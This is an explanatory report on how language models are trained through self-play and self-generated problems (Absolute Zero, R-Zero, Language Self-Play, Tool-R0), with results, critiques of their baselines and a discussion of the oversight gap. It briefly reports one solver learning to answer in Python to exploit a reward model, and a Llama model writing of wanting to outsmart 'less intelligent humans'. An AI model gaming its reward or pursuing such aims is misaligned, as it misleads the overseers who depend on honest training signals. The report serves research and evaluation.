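# Measuring how far AI systems can improve themselves through self-play and self-generated training data

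## What does it mean for an AI system to improve itself?

An AI system improves itself when it takes part in producing a better version of itself. It may write its own training problems, grade its own answers, or carry out engineering work that people would otherwise do. The idea predates any system that could attempt it. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Game programs were the first to do something like this in practice. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on language models that train against themselves, traces the method back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro trained in the 1990s by having it play against itself.

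Most research on self-improving language models is very recent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers, and the number of papers per quarter in its main sample rose from single digits in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. The survey defines improvement as relative to some evaluator that determines what counts as "better", and it traces the field's characteristic failures to this dependence on an evaluator.

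### Models, weights and verifiers

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It writes whole answers by predicting repeatedly. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in a neural network (layers of simple processing units). Large models have billions of weights. During training, the model makes an attempt, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

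Developers train AI models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the first stage, pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a reward or a penalty, and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check.

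The verifier is whatever does the checking. In the broad sense, it may be a program that runs the code, a proof checker, a vote among several answers, or another model. Chen and colleagues reserve the word for checkers that are guaranteed to be sound and call the rest judges. The guarantee matters more than the name, because a proof accepted by a sound proof checker is valid, whereas a second model's approval of an essay is only weak evidence that the essay is good.

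### One round of the loop

Self-play is training in which a model, or copies of it, supplies the opponents or problems it learns from. Take a model that can already write simple programs. As it stands before the run begins, it is the base model (the safety report uses that term more narrowly, for whatever comes out of pre-training). One round then goes roughly like this:

1. Propose. The model, in the role of proposer, writes a problem: a function to code, with tests that a correct function must pass.
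2. Solve. The same model or a copy of it, in the role of solver, makes eight separate attempts.
3. Check. A computer runs the attempts against the tests. Say three pass and five fail; a pass scores 1 and a failure 0.
4. Select. A filter, or data gate, decides whether the problem may enter training. It throws out problems whose tests crash, and often those that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong.
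5. Update. The weights shift so that answers like the three passes become more likely and answers like the five failures less likely. The updated model starts the next round.

Problems that the solver always passes or always fails are dropped because they provide no training signal. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the signal for an attempt is its score minus the average score of its group. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and three of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.375, so each pass counts +0.625 and each failure −0.375. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt counts 0, and the model learns nothing from the computing time spent. A loop therefore needs problems near the limit of what the solver can do, and that limit moves as the solver improves. A self-generated curriculum is a sequence of problems that the system writes and keeps adjusting to its own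 level.

Nobody in this loop writes problems or marks answers, though people still chose the base model, wrote the prompts and built the system that runs the tests. The loop counts as self-improvement under the definition proposed in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), which requires autonomy (no continuing human annotation or correction) and continuity (each round builds on the results of the last). The definition explicitly allows outside components, including verifiers and teacher models, as long as the loop runs by itself once someone has started it. This is permissive enough that a weak model learning automatically from a much stronger teacher would qualify. An evaluator who wants to know what the weak model achieved alone would have to subtract the teacher's contribution.

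### Three processes under one name

The loop above updates a model's weights using data the model generated. People designed the procedure, and if it works, the model gets better at the kind of problem the verifier can check. Chen and colleagues place 340 of their papers in this category.

An AI agent can also do the engineering work of training another model, and its own weights need not change. An agent is a model that software connects to tools, such as a code editor and a command line, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. To train a model, it writes the code, starts the runs, reads the results and picks what to try next. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests each new release on a small version of this job. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original tests for correct results.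 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The company cautions that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The exercise makes the training code faster without making Claude itself more capable.

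Recursive improvement is a claim about what happens over many rounds, namely that each gain makes the next one easier or larger. Neither of the other two processes implies it. Suppose a first round adds 10 points on some open-ended scale of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain approaches 20 points and never passes it, however long the loop runs. More generally, if the first gain is g and each gain is r times the last, the gains sum to g/(1 − r) when r is below 1. When r is above 1, every round adds more than the previous one. The model improves itself in both cases, but only the second is recursive in the sense that interested Good. (Gains of constant size that arrive in less and less time would also count.)

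Other writers define recursive self-improvement differently, which causes confusion. Anthropic defines it as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet". That definition concerns who does the work, which is a separate question from how gains grow. An AI system might build its successor unaided but find each generation harder to improve than the last. Gains might also compound while people still choose the research directions, which Anthropic thinks is where its evidence points. Chen and colleagues say that open-ended recursive improvement begins when a system modifies both itself and the standard by which it judges improvement. By that criterion, almost all the work in their survey is bounded, with an automatic signal and people who audit the outcome.

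### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the best-known case of self-play that passed human level. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate copy for each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Each copy started from random weights and learned by playing only against itself.

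For any position, AlphaZero's neural network puts out a probability for every move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. During training the program did not simply play the likeliest move. It first ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, using p and v to decide which lines deserved attention, and this search produced a revised set of move probabilities, π. At the end of the game the rules fixed the result, z, as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the weights, θ, to make this quantity small:

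(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the real result. The second pulls its immediate choice of move towards the choice it made after looking ahead, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large. Much of the learning comes from the second term. Looking ahead usually leads to a better move, so every position provides a training target slightly above the network's current level, and a better network makes the next search better too.

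AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, and Elmo, the shogi champion program, in under two. Chess programs had already been stronger than any person for years, so beating Stockfish meant playing well beyond human level. In a fuller evaluation, summarised a year after the first results in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), it won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. AlphaZero needed 8 hours of training to surpass the version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, according to the earlier account, and 30 hours according to the later one.

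Three features of board games made this possible. The rules are fixed and complete, so the program could look ahead by computing exactly what position would follow any move. Every finished game has an indisputable result. Generating games requires only computation, and 5,000 processors generated 44 million chess games in nine hours. Self-play also provides a suitable opponent, since a copy of the player is always about as strong as the player.

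Even so, AlphaZero's learning "from scratch" started with more than the rules. Silver and colleagues report that they also built in an encoding of the board and the moves, the typical number of legal moves (which set how much the program experimented), and a cap on the length of games. They also needed outside opponents to measure how good AlphaZero was, because a program playing itself always takes half the points, however well it plays.

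### What open-ended language tasks lack

The 2018 account suggested that the method might extend to any game of perfect information, in which both players see the whole position. Most tasks people give a language model are very different from such games.

Unlike a game, language has no rulebook to simulate. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) points out that in games and robotics, a simulator can put the learner in any situation, whereas language models learn from prompts that mostly come from people. The number and difficulty of those prompts therefore limit what the model can learn. A model can write an unlimited number of its own prompts, but some may be unsound, such as an exam question with two right answers or none. Games avoid this problem because legal moves always lead to legal positions.

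Tasks such as writing a short story or proposing a scientific hypothesis also have no certain winner, so a model usually acts as judge. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily surface features mislead such judges, using 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone might sway the choice between answers. Without written criteria, the nine models tested preferred the better answer between 36% and 54% of the time on average, which is about the rate expected by chance. With a rubric, a written list of criteria, the range rose to between 64% and 84%. The examples were few and deliberately tricky, so judges presumably do better on ordinary material. But training reinforces whatever earns reward, so it will tend to find the tricky cases without anyone designing them.

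Without a reliable score, the loop also has no way to measure how difficult a task is. In the coding example, three passes in eight attempts showed that the problem was about the right difficulty. Yu and colleagues point out that there is no comparable figure for creative writing, so a proposer may alternate between trivial tasks and ones that are far too hard.

Programming and mathematics fall between chess and short-story writing in how reliably results can be checked. A compiler, test suite or symbolic checker can often check an answer reliably, and Yu and colleagues found that existing studies of language-model self-play are concentrated in these fields. *SPADE* notes that rewards are still sparse there. AlphaZero also received only one result per game, but its search supplied a training target for every move, whereas a solver that fails a hard problem in all eight attempts gets no information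 about which step went wrong.

### Why evaluators want to measure it

AI development currently relies heavily on inputs that only people can supply, including text and labour. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast that, if trends continue, developers will train models on roughly the whole stock of public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. They did not expect progress to end there, and named machine-generated data as one possible way to continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls post-training highly labour-intensive, but adds that synthetic data is making it less so. Yang and colleagues suggest that human supervision may also become a limit, because once a model is about as good as its human supervisors, their corrections may carry too little information to improve it further.

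A loop that worked well would loosen all of these limits at once, but it is hard to say how much faster development would go. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did 90% of the work of building a model instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old pace, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. If AI systems took over the entire process, the company expects the supply of computing power to set the pace. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, likewise expect computing bottlenecks and practical friction to dampen any acceleration, though they consider at least some speed-up plausible.

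For people outside the companies, the concern is that AI could advance faster than they can respond. They already know little about how developers build the most advanced models, and least of all about systems that a company uses only internally. Policymakers also face what the safety report calls the evidence dilemma: acting early may prove useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Faster development would leave less time to gather evidence, and it would not by itself speed up institutions that take years to respond to a technology.

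Chan and colleagues describe the danger as an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more experiments and code to review each week while leaving fewer human researchers who understand them. It could also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs that other AI tools can read. Which effect will dominate is an empirical question, but Chan and colleagues find the existing data poorly suited to answering it because current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and provide little information about the consequences of automation. Drawing on 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues identify measurement good enough for governance as the most neglected area in the field. For example, a regulator cannot tell from a coding score alone whether the model needed a hundred thousand human-written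 problems to reach it or none.

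## How do self-play loops for language models work, and what gains do they report?

The first self-training methods for language models needed people to supply the problems. STaR, from 2022, had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers. It kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process with the improved model. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning, 2024) also needed human-written answers. The model learned to tell those answers from its own earlier ones, which made its writing more like the human examples. SPIN can't improve the model further once the two look alike.

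The next step was to have the model write the problems too. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in the early 2000s explored a setup in which one agent invents questions for another to answer. Minimo (2024) applied it to formal mathematics by training a system that makes conjectures alongside one that tries to prove them. In 2025 several groups built similar loops around general-purpose language models, mostly small ones that anyone can download, from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. A "7B" model has about 7 billion weights, and the largest model in the results below has 14 billion.

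### Absolute Zero: running code to check the answers

In Absolute Zero, a single model plays both proposer and solver, and the programming language Python serves as the verifier. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it, and Python runs the program to find the output. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results. For the input [1, 2, 3], the output is 12. Hiding one part or another produces three kinds of task:

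- Deduction: the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- Abduction: the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that would produce it. Here [6] is as good as [1, 2, 3], because Python simply runs the program on whatever the solver suggests.
- Induction: the solver sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that fits them. Python then tries that program on further pairs that the solver has not seen.

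A filter removes programs that crash, load certain risky packages, or give different outputs when run twice. To encourage variety, the proposer's prompt includes some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to propose something different. Zhao and colleagues started the process with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 0 if the solver's attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, and otherwise 1 − s, where s is the share that succeed. With eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once and 0.125 for one that it gets right seven times. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for the hardest tasks that the solver can still occasionally do, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Both rewards are grounded, meaning that they depend on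 a check outside the model, so the solver earns nothing for a confident but wrong answer about what a program does.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six maths benchmarks, none of which supplied training problems. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the maths average.

| Base model | Coding | Maths | Overall | Overall gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
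| Qwen2.5-3B, coder version | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general version | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coder version | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, coder version | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

Among the coder models, larger ones gained more overall, and Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the method will benefit from scale. But the trend comes entirely from maths. The coding gains were 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points, with no pattern by size. The 14B model also started out worse at maths than the 7B model, which is odd for a larger model from the same family. Perhaps the tests missed some of the mathematical ability it had before training, in which case part of its 22.8-point maths gain is not new ability.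 Some of the tests are also very small. AIME, an American maths competition, has 30 questions a year, so the 7B coder model's rise from 6.7% to 20.0% on the 2024 questions amounts to four more correct answers.

Absolute Zero's most noticed claim was that a model trained without human-written problems beat models trained on tens of thousands of them, but this result depends on the base model and the subject. Its 7B coder model scored 50.4, against 48.6 for the best earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained on 57,000 curated maths problems. However, Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from that version. Absolute Zero did much better than its rivals when both started from the coder version, where AceCoder, trained on 22,000 curated coding problems, reached 44.3 at best. In maths, Open-Reasoner-Zero still beat Absolute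 Zero's 7B coder model by 41.6 to 39.1.

On Llama-3.1-8B, SimpleRL gained 4.5 points from human-curated problems, and Absolute Zero gained 3.2 from problems it generated itself. There is no such comparison for the 3B and 14B models. Most of the rival models came from other groups, which used different training recipes, so the scores cannot isolate the effect of the data. A cleaner experiment would train the same model, with the same algorithm and amount of computing, once on human problems and once on its own.

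In one ablation (an experiment that removes a component to see how much it matters), Zhao and colleagues stopped training the proposer role and only prompted it for tasks. The general 7B model still reached 45.4, which accounts for 5.6 of the 7.0 points gained. Most of the gain therefore came from practising on self-written, machine-checked tasks, while learning to write better tasks added relatively little.

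The Llama run also produced some strange reasoning. In one case the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few odd passages from a small model do not show that it has a stable goal, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain where this one came from. They conclude that such loops still need human oversight, even if nobody has to write the problems.

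### R-Zero: letting the majority decide

Running code can check answers only for problems that can be written as code. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the outside check. It starts with two copies of the base model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn, holding one fixed while the other learns. The proposer writes maths problems. The solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label, which training treats as correct whether or not it is. Under this self-consistency reward, an answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.

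Let p be the share of the ten answers that agree with the majority. The proposer's reward is

1 − 2|p − 1/2|

If eight of the ten answers agree, p is 0.8, which is 0.3 away from one half, so the problem scores 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. It scores 1 if five agree and 0 if all ten agree. A penalty then discourages repetition. If near-copies of the same problem make up a quarter of a batch, each loses 0.25.

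A target of one half maximises the variance of the reward (how widely the scores spread). For a reward that is either 1 or 0, the variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.16 when p is 0.8. Huang and colleagues justify the target with earlier theoretical work in which higher variance guarantees that the solver is further from the best achievable behaviour and so has more to learn. The weakness is that p measures agreement rather than accuracy. The solver's answers might split evenly because the problem is at the edge of its ability or because the question is ambiguous, and the proposer earns the same reward in both cases.

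After training the proposer, the system generates 8,000 problems and keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree. Answering each problem ten times takes 80,000 attempts per round before the solver's training begins. The filter is partly a quality check, since very low agreement often means a question makes no sense. Without the filter, one model's average on general reasoning tests fell by more than 6 points, although its maths average fell by less than 1.

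Huang and colleagues ran three rounds on four base models, two from the Qwen3 family and two OctoThinker models, which other researchers built by training Llama further. These are the average scores on seven maths benchmarks. The second column of scores comes from solvers that practised on problems from an untrained proposer.

| Base model | Before | Untrained proposer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
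| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 38.2 | 38.5 |

Every average rises in every round, but the Qwen models make most of their gains in the first: 5.5 of 6.5 points for the 4B model and 4.2 of 5.5 for the 8B. Some individual scores fell, however. On the 2025 AIME questions, Qwen3-4B rose from 6.2 to 9.2 after one round, then fell to 4.3, below its starting score. Training the proposer made more difference here than in Absolute Zero, at least for Qwen3-4B, where it added 3.7 points in the first round. For OctoThinker-3B, it added about a quarter of a point.

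The labels became less accurate as the problems got harder. Huang and colleagues checked the voted labels for 200 problems from each round against answers from GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI. The labels matched GPT-4o's answers 79% of the time in round one, 69% in round two and 63% in round three. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so the true figures may differ, but a fall of 16 points is too large to be explained by the sample size. By the third round, more than a third of the training answers were probably wrong. The solver still improved that round, so training can evidently tolerate many wrong labels. Huang and colleagues nevertheless call the decline a potential bottleneck. Nothing inside the loop would reveal it, since the reward looked normal throughout because the proposer kept finding problems that split the solver's answers roughly in half.

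R-Zero can also prepare a model for ordinary training. A model fine-tuned on a labelled maths dataset scored 2.35 points higher if it had gone through R-Zero first. This is useful to a developer who already has human data, but it is little evidence of how far a model could get without any.

### Language Self-Play: one model in two modes

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* takes the method out of maths and code and into everyday instructions. The model is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to follow requests. With a special prompt it acts as proposer and writes an instruction, and without that prompt it acts as solver and responds. A separate reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, scores the response. The solver tries to raise the score and the proposer tries to lower it:

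min over proposer, max over solver, of the average of R(q, a)

where q is the instruction, a is the response and R is the reward model's score. This differs from the two systems above in an important way. Absolute Zero and R-Zero pay nothing for a problem on which the solver's attempts give no useful signal, but here the proposer does best when the solver does worst. The examples in the paper drift accordingly. After 500 training steps the proposer asked about Montessori classrooms. After 1,000 it wanted instructions for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank, and after 1,500 it wanted a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

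The purely competitive version sometimes degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when nobody had asked for code, because those answers scored well. To fix this, the researchers added a second reward, in which a fixed copy of the original model scores each exchange out of seven for qualities such as clarity and usefulness, and both players receive that score. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

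They measured the results on AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions on which GPT-4o picks the better of two responses. The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original. Because ties count separately, the original model would win about a third of comparisons with itself, so the gain is roughly 7 points. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing dataset of instructions, won 40.9% using the same reward model. In a second experiment, the researchers trained that model further with self-play, which raised its win rate to 43.1%.

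The second gain was uneven. On Vicuna, a set of open-ended conversational questions within AlpacaEval, the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, but it fell on Koala, a set closer to what people ask chatbots. The researchers suspect that the proposer's tidy, structured style of question caused the drop. The comparison with conventional training on the same base model is better controlled than most in this field, but it covers only one 3B model on one benchmark, with a model as judge. The paper doesn't report how much compute was used, and it includes no maths or coding tests to show whether other abilities improved or declined.

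### Tool use and agents

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, early 2026) uses self-play to train an agent to call tools, such as a function that searches for flights given a date and a destination. The proposer writes a user's request, a list of invented tools and the call that would satisfy the request. A program then checks that the tool is on the list, that the call includes every required detail, and that those details appear in the request. These checks catch malformed tasks but cannot establish that the call is what a real user would have wanted, so the solver also rates how well the request, tools and call fit together.

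Like R-Zero, Tool-R0 trains separate copies of the model as proposer and solver. Its difficulty reward is a compromise that gives the full amount for any task the solver gets right between 25% and 75% of the time and declines gradually outside that range. For R-Zero, "correct" only means agreeing with the majority. For eight attempts, the three difficulty rewards are as follows:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Tool-R0 |
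| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

The gradual decline matters because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. Replacing it with a hard cut-off cost 3.7 points.

Training ran for three rounds of 50 steps. In each round, the proposer wrote 10,000 candidate tasks, which were filtered down to 2,000. Across five tool-calling benchmarks, the average score rose from 15.5 to 31.1 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 24.9 to 47.3 for the 1.5B model, from 43.8 to 48.6 for the 3B model, and from 37.9 to 42.5 for Llama-3.2-3B. (These averages are calculated from the five individual scores and differ from the paper's printed averages by up to about 2 points.) All four models had already been trained to follow instructions. The smaller models gained most, whereas in Absolute Zero the larger models did. Acikgoz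 and colleagues suggest that small models approach their ceiling sooner. The smallest models may also have lacked basic skills at the start, since the benchmarks require calls in an exact structure and the 0.5B model initially scored 1.6% on one of them.

Acikgoz and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model on four curated datasets with identical settings, a fairer test than comparing finished models from different groups. Tool-R0 scored 47.3, while the best curated dataset reached 46.1 with 4,000 examples. Their conclusion that the model "knows best what data it needs" seems too strong, because Tool-R0 came first on only one of the five benchmarks, SealTool, where it led by 10 points. At least one curated dataset did better on each of the other four, and two of the four datasets have a higher average than Tool-R0 if SealTool is left out. The results suggest that self-generated tasks roughly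 matched curated ones for a model of this size.

Tool-R0's score fell by 17 points when the proposer and solver shared one set of weights, as they do in Absolute Zero and Language Self-Play. Acikgoz and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicting updates from the two roles. Freezing the proposer lowered the score by 6 points, compared with 1.4 for the nearest equivalent in Absolute Zero. The results may differ simply because tool calling is a different task from predicting what code does. But the papers use different models, tasks and rewards, so nobody can yet say in general whether the two roles should share weights or how much training the proposer helps.

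Other systems vary this setup. *Agent0* (2025) also starts two competing agents from one base model, but gives them a Python tool for working on maths problems over several steps. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the approach to agents that use a search tool, and reports that they match or exceed strong baselines trained on human data. *MM-Zero* (2026), for models that handle images, adds a third role that writes code to draw the picture each question is about. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) keeps R-Zero's reward but has several solvers vote, and gives the proposer extra reward when the solvers disagree.

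### What reruns and missing baselines reveal

R-Zero's code is public, and later papers, including *Questioning the Questions* (2026), run it as a baseline for their own methods. One such rerun raises a problem with how researchers measure the gains. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, ran R-Zero again on Qwen3-4B. Four of the seven also worked on the original, so this is not an independent replication. Even so, the two sets of figures are quite different:

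| Benchmark | Original, before → after | Rerun, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.8 → 92.1 | 72.6 → 90.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 37.4 → 51.5 | 51.6 → 54.2 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 20.9 → 27.6 | 25.4 → 27.8 |
| BBEH (hard reasoning puzzles) | 7.6 → 10.4 | 8.1 → 10.4 |

The two papers' scores after training agree to within 3 points. Their scores before training differ by 14 or 15 points on two of the four tests, even though they should come from the same untouched model. The gain on MMLU-Pro is therefore 14 points in one paper and less than 3 in the other, and the gain on GSM8K is 4 points in one and 18 in the other. The papers do not explain the difference. A likely cause is that the scores of a base model with no training in answering questions depend heavily on how the tester words the prompt and extracts the answer. The model may be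 able to answer correctly, but not in a form the scoring program can read.

The same thing may have happened in R-Zero's original results. OctoThinker-8B's MMLU-Pro score rose from 20.2 to 41.5 after it practised on maths problems from an untrained proposer, and three full rounds of R-Zero left it at 40.9. MMLU-Pro also covers law, biology and economics, and a little maths practice is unlikely to have taught the model that much about them. It more plausibly learned to present its answers properly, which any form of training might have taught it.

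The rerun also supplies a baseline that the original lacked, General-Reasoner, which learned from 232,000 problems collected from the web. On nine maths and general benchmarks, the results were:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Zero achieved about half the gain from human-sourced web problems on the 4B model and about three-fifths on the 8B. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R-Zero because it practised only maths, while the web problems covered many subjects. The Absolute Zero scores come from a different group's report, so small differences between Absolute Zero and R-Zero mean little.

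The main results of both R-Zero and Absolute Zero lack a more basic control, a run in which the rewards carry no information. R-Zero cites earlier work that trained reasoning models with random rewards. If random labels produced a similar gain on the same base model, the gain could not be attributed to the voted labels. Without that run, the closest control is training on questions from an untrained proposer, which produced almost half of R-Zero's three-round gain in maths on Qwen3-8B.

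## How much human input remains in a loop described as data-free?

"Zero data" usually means that nobody gave the system a set of problems and answers to train on. Chengsong Huang, R-Zero's first author, told VentureBeat that the method "entirely bypasses the fundamental bottleneck" of finding, labelling and curating datasets. This saves real work, but people still supply much else, and how much varies between systems that use the same label. *Dr. Zero* has "without Training Data" in its full title but claims only to do without curated questions and answers. Its agents use a search tool, and the text such tools return comes largely from people.

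### Before the first round

The largest human contribution is the text the base model learned from. Some runs also start from a model with further training. Language Self-Play and Tool-R0 both began with models that already followed instructions, and Language Self-Play scored every response with a reward model trained on human preferences. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which its developers had already trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

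Most loops then need something to start from. *LongZero* (2026) mentions a system that needs only a prompt naming a topic. Absolute Zero had its one trivial program, though Zhao and colleagues say the base model could have started without it. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) began with 32 tasks in Python and 24 in a small language they had invented. They don't say who or what wrote these tasks, which count as human examples only if people wrote them. According to *MM-Zero*, loops for models that handle images typically need some pictures too, though the system it describes draws its own.

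People also write the prompts, which contain their ideas about what makes a good problem. One of the proposer's prompts in Absolute Zero calls for something like an IQ test, with varied, creative inputs that are hard but not impossible. Yu and colleagues, who reran R-Zero, tell the proposer in their own system to write problems that fewer than 30% of college students could solve.

### Verifiers, filters and rewards

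Somebody has to build the verifier and decide what it accepts. For Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues banned 15 Python modules, including those for random numbers and dates. They set penalties of 0.5 for a wrong but properly formatted answer and 1 for a badly formatted one.

Human design work can determine whether the loop functions at all. Pu and colleagues tested the same rewards with and without a data gate, which admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. Accuracy in Python reached 67% to 71% with the gate and fell below 1% without it. The loop needed no human labels in either case, but someone had to come up with the gate.

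R-Zero has no outside verifier, so more depends on the voting rule, agreement filter and repetition penalty that Huang and colleagues chose.

### Adjustments made after seeing results

Some human input arrives only once a run is under way. Bailey and colleagues call their method Self-Guided Self-Play because a third copy of the model, the guide, scores the proposer's problems. The guide's own judgement was not enough at first. The researchers did a long test run, read the problems it generated, identified flaws and rewrote the guide's prompt to mark those flaws down. The final prompt asks for three ratings, which a formula combines:

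score = relevance (0 to 5) + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Complexity runs from 0 to 4, and a rating of 3 or 4 sets the whole score to zero. The prompt penalises conclusions that join unrelated alternatives with "or", which the proposer tends to produce without the guide. People wrote the standard that the model applies, after seeing what went wrong. They also gave no reward to any proof that used Lean's "try" command, because the solver often got stuck in endless loops with it.

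Zhao and colleagues were unusually open about what they tried and dropped. Their appendix lists about ten variants, including a fourth type of task, rewards for complexity and diversity, and the removal of comments from programs. They judged several by their effect on benchmark scores. Choosing this way lets information from the benchmark shape the design, even if no benchmark question enters training.

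The same problem arises when people choose which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to report. Huang and colleagues highlight the peak score each model reached during training. This makes no difference to their maths averages, which were highest in the last round for all four models, but it can inflate the score on a single benchmark. Qwen3-4B, for example, peaked on the 2025 AIME questions after one round. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error of about 2 points. The highest score will then be about 2.3 points too high on average.

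People also decide when to stop training. Zhao and colleagues trained for 500 steps and Huang and colleagues for three rounds. A loop that improves and then declines will look like a success or a failure depending on that decision.

### Help from stronger models

Bailey and colleagues also used other AI systems. The base model produced guide ratings in a readable format only 54.7% of the time, so they fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which raised the figure above 99%. The fine-tuning was meant to fix the formatting, but each example also contained GPT-4.1 mini's assessment of a problem, so the guide may have learned some of that model's judgement too. The researchers could probably have trained the base model on its own readable ratings instead, which would have shown whether it could guide itself without a teacher.

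Stronger models also helped choose the system's target problems, which were Lean versions of maths problems, mostly from a public collection that runs from primary school to university level. Two other theorem provers removed easy problems, and one of them also removed problems it could disprove. GPT-5 mini then screened 5,000 of the remaining problems and removed those it judged impossible to prove, leaving 3,323. The baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning, used the same list, so this filtering does not bias the comparison. It does raise the share of problems that either method could solve, and it kept the proposer from writing stepping stones towards false statements.

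### What extra outside input buys

The best evidence on the value of human data comes from experiments that add a little of it. Yu and colleagues built R-Few on R-Zero and gave it a random 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples) of WebInstruct, the set of 232,000 web questions and answers used to train General-Reasoner. The proposer's prompt includes zero to five of these examples each time it generates a problem. The solver trains on the human and generated problems that it answers correctly 30% to 70% of the time, with extra weight on the human ones.

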